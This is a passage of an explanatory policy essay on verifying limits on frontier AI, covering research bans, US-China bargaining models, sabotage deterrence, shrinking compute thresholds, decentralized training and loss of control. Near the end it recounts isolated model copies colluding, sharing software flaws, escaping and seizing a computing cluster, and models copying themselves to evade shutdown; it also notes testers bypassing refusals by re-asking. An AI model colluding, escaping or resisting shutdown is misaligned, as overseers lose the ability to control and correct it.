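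Researchers don't need many chips to try out an idea. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring, so much of the research it bans could take place on hardware it allows. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

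Large experiments still matter because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a big one. Someone working in secret with small experiments could collect promising ideas but would have trouble learning which were worth using. Inspectors would have a much better chance of catching large experiments, and catching them would limit how useful the small ones were.

Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on research. The most promising for detecting secret projects is to encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information and has paid out more than $2 billion. A treaty could add asylum for the whistleblower's family. Governments could also interview researchers, search offices with a warrant from an international judge, or set up fake projects to catch people willing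 to join a real one. For known AI companies, the options include permanent auditors, software that scans code for forbidden methods, and signed statements from several employees that no banned research is under way.

Many of these methods are only ideas. Software can already scan code for bugs, but inspectors would have to know that a company had shown it all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI doing the scanning. The list also includes lie detectors, which scientists haven't established as reliable for screening. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another's facilities, but no country has ever used that right.

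Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden research. Under the draft treaty, medium-sized training runs may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a company's code would be evidence that someone had been developing better ones. A model unexpectedly good for its size would be another clue.

The number of people involved is manageable. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands could contribute to frontier research, and guesses that a ban would reduce their total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Most people don't want to go to prison, and investors wouldn't fund illegal work. But that guess assumes humans do the research. Anyone can copy an AI system that does research, and a small one might run on ordinary hardware. Inspectors could at least monitor an AI system more closely than anyone would want to monitor a person.

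Deciding what counts as forbidden is also difficult. In the discussion with the AI Futures Project, the critic who wants to destroy chip factories imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use, though academics suspect it also makes the AI smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it investigates, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique, and no leader wants a crisis over it. The critic doubts that regulators could do more than halve the speed of research this way, and trusts governments much more to control physical objects. The example is invented, but regulators already face similar arguments about which AI incidents a company has to report.

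### Would this be mass surveillance?

Critics of Plan A have called it an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander's reply, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares its rules to the way the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and the pharmacies that buy from them must register and accept inspections. Most people never notice these rules, though doctors and patients complain about the paperwork. AI chips should be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories and go to bigger customers.

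Alexander also points out that hardly anyone called it dystopian when the Trump administration introduced rules for some chip sales to China in January 2026. The rules, which are not part of Plan A, require chipmakers to check their customers' identity and physical security, and to send chips to an outside laboratory that confirms how powerful they are.

Ordinary computers would be exempt. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, and that even a government couldn't do that secretly. If production of consumer devices doubled, governments might have to tax them or redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI. The plan would also stop companies from training new models whose weights anyone can download, which Alexander accepts is a real loss of freedom.

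His reply is convincing about chips but much less so about bans on research, which affect people directly. Under the draft treaty, governments would track the jobs of people who used to work on banned topics and have foreign officials interview them. Scher's later list adds monitoring software on researchers' work devices. These measures would affect perhaps tens of thousands of people, far fewer than "mass surveillance" suggests, but they would be an exceptional intrusion into scientific work. If catching forbidden research also required inspectors to read what people ask AI systems, billions of people would be affected. The sealed computers in the network-tap design might make that unnecessary, which is a strong reason to develop them before anyone needs them.

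A government that can switch off every large data centre could also use that power against companies or political opponents it dislikes. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse parts of their system, but argue that the present race is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. That argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon. Kokotajlo suggests giving a congressional committee or the Supreme Court oversight of the president's decisions about AI. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on downloadable models, but leave out the requirement to publish research that is meant to balance them.

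## Would the United States and China both accept limits?

The United States and China might each prefer a joint stop to a reckless race but still refuse to stop, because the other might carry on. Inspectors can count chips only where governments let them in.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on this problem. In his example, survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them breaks away alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives the other payoffs:

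| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 2.5 each | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
| US advances | US 3.2, China 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The United States scores higher by advancing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and score 1.0, although each would have scored 2.5 if both had accepted limits.

Leaders would be tempted to cheat only if they believed that advancing alone was fairly safe. By Gan's formula, a leader who put the risk of advancing alone above 34% would rather keep to a joint pause than break it. That leader would still not want to pause alone, but would need reassurance that the other side was pausing too, more than threats. Convincing leaders of the danger could therefore partly replace inspections.

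### Why an agreement has a clock

In Gan's model, the country that is behind advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to pick up and has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own, slower research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up.

However, Gan took both numbers, including the 12 months, from the AI Futures Project. He calculated that if they are right, borrowed ideas must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. If borrowed ideas supplied only 41%, catching up would take 7.6 months. ChinaTalk's view that Chinese laboratories rely heavily on American advances fits the higher share, but Gan has no direct measurement of that share.

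If the American lead is about 12 months, the United States could gain a lot by pausing alone. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A 12-month American pause devoted to safety research reduces this to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length reduces it to 27%. An agreement matters more for longer pauses, because the United States would lose its lead after a year of pausing alone, while a joint pause could continue. A 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7%, but this holds only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Otherwise, the risk is still 79%.

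The design of a domestic limit also matters. In the simulation, a rule that caps the monthly risk from American AI raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader mainly at the end, when the models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

A joint pause also has to deter secret training. If inspectors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a 68% chance of the 3.2 payoff for undetected cheating and a 32% chance of 1.0 average about 2.5, the same as the payoff for complying.

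Few governments would accept those odds, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would accept in the example.

A pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Both countries' models stay frozen, but their compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Each side needs more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. Once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation. In the main example, this happens at month 18.9 of a planned 36.

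| Change to the main example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Responding to a violation takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

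If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost as long as it needs to. After month 31.8, a side that cheated would not have time to catch up before the planned restart.

The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The results also depend on how dangerous the race is. With the risks from Gan's own simulation, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

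The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, and it supports Tom Davidson's proposal to restrict new data centres first, because the catch-up time in the model would stop falling if compute stopped growing. Plan A instead lets compute grow during a five-year pause, by the end of which China would have caught up in algorithms. Either monitoring would have to be much cheaper than in Gan's main example, or Plan A's scheme for destroying data centres would have to work.

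Gan's monitoring cost also leaves out the risk of revealing secrets. Inspectors in an American data centre might learn things that help China's military, and inspectors in a Chinese one might learn things that help the American military. If governments give that risk the same weight as the cost of inspections, the total cost doubles, and no agreement is possible in the example.

### Does China want a tie?

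*Introducing Plan A* argues that China would accept limits because it is losing, and an enforced tie would improve its position. It also argues that Beijing has much the same worries about AI as Washington. The spending gap is large. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

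But a tie is a concession by the United States. Suppose Washington expected to win 60% of the strategic control in a race, and the deal enforced an equal split. By Gan's formula, China's gain from cooperating would rise from 1.38 to 1.74, and America's would fall from 1.62 to 1.26. Both countries would still do better than in a race, but only because racing is so dangerous in this example. A president who saw no risk of catastrophe and expected to win 80% of the control would refuse the deal, because he would get 3.4 from racing and only 2.8 from the deal.

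*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* likewise argues that giving China access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but put off Washington. A deal that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

China may also not think it is losing. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists industries where China leads, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and drones. It expresses doubt that being about eight months behind in AI models would lead a rising power to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, leading Chinese developers are less focused on artificial general intelligence than American ones, and China treats AI as a means rather than an end. A government that expects AI to make factories more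 productive has less reason to fear a gap of a few months than one that expects AI to determine which country dominates the world.

One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that the argument for Chinese consent would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't realise that a small gap could be fatal. He added that Washington would then have more reason to want a deal. He is right, but this also means the two governments may never want a deal at the same time, because rapid American progress would frighten Beijing into negotiating while making Washington more confident of winning.

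Chinese officials also have historical reasons for caution. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert quoted in *MAD problem*, says Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, and worry about locking China into second place. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing about the nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark in an opinion piece is weak evidence, but it matches Zhao's account. Plan A's offer of an equal position would at least address the fear of second place.

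### Would a bigger American lead help?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) recommends an American lead rather than a tie. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and it leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are level or only a few months behind. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate.

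The plan relies on China's shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories get around the shortage by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and distilling American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic wants the government to close all three routes.

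A longer lead would give an American president more room to slow down. In Gan's model, the follower takes 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12 if the flow of ideas to it is halved. A lead of 12 to 24 months would roughly match the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. But a lead helps safety only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, and Trump cites America's lead as a reason not to slow down.

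Anthropic says talks with China have the best prospects when America is far ahead. Gan's results give some reason to doubt this. If the leader expects 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, and the agreement preserves that share, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement lasts until month 10.8 instead of 18.9. A big lead gives Washington more time to respond to cheating, but it also makes a deal on American terms less attractive to Beijing. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is another reason to check its argument.

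### Could threats of sabotage restrain both sides?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the two countries could restrain each other without first agreeing on anything. Suppose the United States began an all-out project to build superintelligence. China would be at America's mercy if the project succeeded, and in danger if the United States lost control of the AI. China would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finished, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

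Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting a model's weights or making chips fail more often. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missile strikes. Large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and a rival could sabotage the construction during that time. They want both countries to state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that neither attacks a site that only serves chatbot customers. They have little faith in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger it.

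The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important way, because mutual danger could make both sides of an AI race hurry. A country that strikes first with nuclear weapons has to fear retaliation, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate. Waiting wouldn't keep a country safe either, because it would suffer too if the winner lost control of its AI.

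Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't need retaliation because the sabotage comes before anyone wins. They compare the sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objection, but a rival then has to recognise a dangerous project while there is still time to stop it.

Critics doubt that it could. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points to unclear red lines, limited visibility and the difficulty of proving who carried out an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody can monitor the proposed red lines, and that sabotage might not stop a project. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of building their successors. Even METR's investigators, who had access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate the speed-up from AI within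 a wide range, and foreign spies would probably know less.

Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is useful. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how bad it would have to be, and no country has tested that threat by taking down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. A cyberattack is feasible on that timescale, though a government with only a few months would have to skip most of the careful escalation.

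Sabotage might delay a project, but it seems a poor basis for limits that have to last for years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better chips and algorithms would make sabotage only a temporary deterrent, and that deterrence could then end in military escalation. Sabotage may work best as a backup to an agreement. In Gan's model, a country that catches the other cheating can only restart the race. If it could disable the secret project instead, it would depend less on its lead, provided it knew where the project was.

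### What did the two governments agree in 2026?

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, less than two weeks after Trump rejected the slowdown that American AI companies had requested. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind.

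He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps even two, far above 80,000 Hours' estimate of six and a half months. If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than most advocates of a slowdown assume. But he draws the opposite conclusion, saying that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", which inspections would require it to do.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. China's account was vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump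 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check it.

It builds on a promise from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). If Bessent's version is accurate, the principle now covers major conventional operations too. Both promises concern the use of AI in war, so a country could keep them while training the largest model it could build.

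Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition, and still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. Washington is following much of Anthropic's advice from May and very little of Plan A.

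Distillation adds to the distrust. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks as a standard technique. The dispute makes it harder to win support for Plan A, which would have American companies publish research that the American government is now trying to keep from China.

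AsiaOne reported in October that China had also proposed export controls on 23 of its own AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft shows that Beijing is willing to license advanced AI, but like Washington's June order against Anthropic, it restricts who gets the technology without limiting training.

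Lower-level contacts have gone further than the leaders have. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that officials could compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, without revealing specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that extract sensitive data. Such exchanges would be useful even without a treaty, and they might help the two countries agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour, which a treaty would require.

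The record of 2026 suggests that the United States and China could agree on a hotline and general principles, but there is no sign that either would accept limits on training. They might act differently after a disaster. Neither government has had to respond to a serious public offer of a verified pause, and governments often reject an idea in public before they negotiate about it.

### What can nuclear treaties teach?

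The most successful precedent is the series of American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. START took effect in 1994 and expired in 2009. New START followed in 2011. Russia suspended it in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and it expired in February 2026. New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, yet both countries broadly kept to the limits for years afterwards.

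An AI agreement probably couldn't survive such a long break in inspections. New START let the United States and Russia each deploy up to 1,550 warheads. A small violation, such as Russia hiding another 50, would have mattered little because the United States could still have destroyed Russia in a war. A secret training run could matter much more if it put one country decisively ahead. AI limits are also harder to verify, because satellites can count missile silos without anyone's permission but can't show what a chip is calculating.

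The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a closer match to Gan's model, because its negotiators also thought in terms of response time. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb in two or three months. The agreement extended this to about a year by removing roughly two-thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and most of its enriched uranium. International inspectors monitored the remaining plants. The warning time did not shrink as long as the limits on centrifuges held. An equivalent AI agreement would limit the number of chips.

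The Iran deal also shows that an agreement can fail even when inspections work. The United States left in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. Better monitoring wouldn't have prevented the American withdrawal, because President Trump objected to the deal's terms. A Chinese leader considering a ten-year AI agreement would have good reason to ask whether the next American president would keep it.

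In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives two reasons why AI should be easier to limit than nuclear weapons. A country's bombs are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks AI systems built under current conditions more likely than not would. A president also couldn't become a dictator at home by using nuclear weapons, but might be able to with superintelligence. If he is right, even a country that is sure of winning has reasons to stop. Those reasons will affect negotiations only if the country's leaders believe them, and Trump has said that AI will never take over.

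## When would it be too late to impose controls?

Leaders who dismiss the danger today could change their minds in 2029 and find that limits on training no longer work. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) identifies 15 developments that would make the halt in MIRI's draft treaty far harder or impossible.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
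| Hardware | Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones | |
| Training limits | | Training spreads across many small sites; bans on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; its weights get out; it runs and spreads without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; war or new alliances rule out a deal | |

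Most of the political problems are reversible. For example, a new president can accept inspections that the last one refused. Problems that involve knowledge and software are mostly harder to undo, because nobody can withdraw a training method once thousands of researchers have read it.

The reversible problems can still do permanent damage. Barnett maps which developments lead to which, and eight of the other fourteen could directly lead to someone training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His term covers any model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially help to build another model that could, including after someone modified it. One of the eight developments is states refusing inspections, so even a two-year refusal could permanently leave a dangerous model in existence.

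Controls also become harder to agree on if people learn to train dangerous models on small clusters. Inspectors then have to visit more places, some of them military, and governments become more likely to refuse inspections. Even talk of a future ban could make controls harder to impose, because a government that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips before it takes effect.

### A limit that covers less each year

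Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train today, about twice as much as Grok 4. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so this run would be 1,000 times over the limit. If better methods divide the compute needed by *g* each year, the run will fit within the limit after log(1,000) ÷ log(*g*) years. The last column gives the time until it needs only 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which the treaty requires no approval.

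| Yearly gain | Fits under 10^24 FLOP | Fits under 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10× | 3 years | 5 years |
| 20× | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

The lowest figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60×, but the median is 16×. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20×, with an 80% interval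 from 2× to 200×.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho explains why the estimates are so uncertain. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful, so each trend line is based on only a handful of AI models. One such line implied a gain of 30,000× a year. Statistical models avoid that problem but need assumptions, such as that every company has equally good methods at any given time. A critic argued that this assumption could make Ho's estimate as much as nine times too fast. Ho's current guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Across that range, the treaty's limit would hold for between 21 months and ten years.

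The source of the gains also matters to a government choosing a limit. Some come from distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That looks like enormous progress because the figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. But a developer can't distil a dangerous model until somebody has trained one, so governments can prevent this if they impose controls before then. Distillation can't explain all the gains, since some studies tried to exclude it and still found very fast progress.

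Other gains may depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models more than small ones: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If most progress works like this, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the draft treaty's limit would stay effective longer than the fast estimates imply. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and its conclusions about frontier models extrapolate across five more orders of magnitude.

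Governments could limit something other than compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity limit wouldn't loosen as training became more efficient. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it would cover only pre-training. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's level might have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between.

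### Models that nobody can take back

Limits on training work best before a dangerous model exists, because once one exists, nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Barnett considers tamper-proof records of the training run, but these might not help, because someone could still recover the weights by measuring physical traces of the chips' work. The developer could do this much more easily than a foreign spy, so even if an American company deleted every copy of its model, China would have reason to doubt it.

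Running a large model still takes more hardware than most people own. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model that anyone can download, take up about 1.56 terabytes and need at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so the published version of Kimi K3 doesn't quite fit.

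That is a thin margin, and it probably wouldn't last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within about a year. A dangerous model might be too big for a small hidden cluster at first, but a smaller one could follow.

Estimates of how soon the public could download an equivalent model depend on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models on a general index. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking was six to seven months.

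The gap could widen again. Tom's Hardware reported in November that stricter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. These comparisons also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, though companies often use their models internally for weeks or months before that. A government that learned of a dangerous model on the day its training ended might have between four months and a year before anyone could download something similar. That is long enough to issue an emergency order, but most laws and treaties take much longer.

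After that, safeguards wouldn't help much. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got round the refusals by asking again. An attempt at a long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. In October, Epoch AI found that another open model, GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

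### Training without one big site

According to *Agora* (2026), a large training run normally requires very fast connections, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. These features also make a large run easy for a government to find.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections would take 5,000 years with the usual method. Newer methods make such training more feasible by letting each site work alone for a while before sharing a compressed summary of what changed. One of them, DiLoCo, can go 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows as more sites join, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre.

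*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run up to March. Participants, who could join and leave freely, together trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in training runs over the internet was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but thought internet runs were unlikely to catch up this decade. They could still become large enough to train a particular dangerous model, because the compute it requires falls over time. Suppose again that the model needs 10^27 FLOP today. Even if that requirement fell only threefold a year, internet runs would meet it in less than two years at their current growth rate.

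They would meet at about 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly six times what Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done in 100 days at its peak. A network that paid its participants, as Bitcoin does, could plausibly grow that large. A treaty would try to stop such a network from forming, so the calculation mainly shows the risk of not having one.

A secret network would be much harder to build. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the draft treaty had a loophole: someone could spread chips across many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. MIRI has since added a limit on memory, which would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places, and any technician could report what they saw. This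 argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run today, but if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, hundreds of sites might be enough.

### From lost options to loss of control

A government that can no longer limit training may still be able to control AI, but only by controlling how people use existing models. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or make sure that chips run only approved models. Both would have to cover every cluster able to run a dangerous model, including small ones in offices and universities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) aims to exempt consumer computers unless advanced models have spread widely or dangerous work needs very little compute. In either case, the surveillance that Plan A's critics fear would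 be much harder to avoid.

If governments can't or won't go that far, they will probably rely on AI systems to defend against other AI systems. People can't review millions of agents by hand, so AI would have to look for intrusions, check other models' work and help build safer successors. This could work if those systems do what people intend. If they don't, they would be well placed to weaken the safeguards on the next generation. Fist and Khan also raise this danger in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*

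In their account of the Hugging Face hack, for example, copies of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be isolated found ways to contact each other and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. The copies shared flaws they had found in the surrounding software, used these to escape, and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster.

A more capable model might obtain its own computing power and copy itself to new servers whenever someone tried to shut it down. Barnett cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, of extreme responses such as shutting down the internet or damaging electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded. By then, people would have lost control in the full sense, without deliberately handing it over as they do in *AI 2027*.

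None of these steps is inevitable. A model that copies itself might be too weak to do much harm. Defenders with early access to the best models could fix software flaws before attackers got equivalent tools, although Fist and Khan think biological attacks would be much harder to prepare for. Researchers may also learn to make powerful AI reliably do what people want. But if that research failed, governments that couldn't limit training would have no good fallback.

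### Acting on uncertain evidence

Barnett advises governments to act early because nobody can identify the last safe moment. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Researchers also can't reliably test whether a model could produce dangerous successors by itself.

His own plan illustrates the problem. It lets people keep running existing models because he thinks none is catastrophically dangerous yet, but his definition of such models includes those that substantially help to build dangerous ones. METR has since attributed most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. Anthropic's staff still direct most of that work, so it is reasonable to say that its models don't meet the definition yet. Someone who thinks they do would have to conclude that it is already too late for a halt that lets people keep running all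 existing models.

The measures Barnett wants now are fairly modest, and none would limit training. New chips would have to report their location to work. Small buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Governments would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange information with rivals about their largest data centres.

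Fist and Khan worry more about the harm controls could do if they turn out to be a mistake. Slowing AI could delay new medicines and other benefits. They also fear that frightened politicians will pass bad laws, and give the proposed ban on new data centres as an example. They would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and chips into safety work or useful applications of existing AI.

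Fist and colleagues propose that any measure taken now should have few downsides if the danger proves small. It shouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they think their preferred approach will be impossible without preparation now, so they agree with Barnett about reporting, verification technology and diplomacy.

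Barnett disagrees more with Fist and Khan about what should trigger a limit. Fist and Khan's thresholds require measurements that Barnett doubts anyone can make, and METR's wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic supports his doubt. But his rules for chips would affect universities and companies with no interest in frontier AI, and a system that can disable a chip that is in the wrong place is open to abuse. Governments would need to limit how the system could be used before they built it.

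Waiting would also make later controls harsher. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP today would have to fall to 10^24 in two years to give the same protection. Today's limit would mainly affect the largest AI companies, while the lower one would also restrict many smaller training runs.

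## How likely are strict controls, and how likely is loss of control?

Forecasters have paid more attention to whether the US government will build advanced AI than to whether it will stop anyone else from building it. Estimates of the likelihood of loss of control are more common, but they range from under 1% to about 50%, and many measure different things.

### A government project to build AI

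*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would develop the first AI to make research on algorithms ten times faster, which is roughly a progress multiplier of 10. Their estimates assumed that someone in the United States would develop this AI by the end of 2035.

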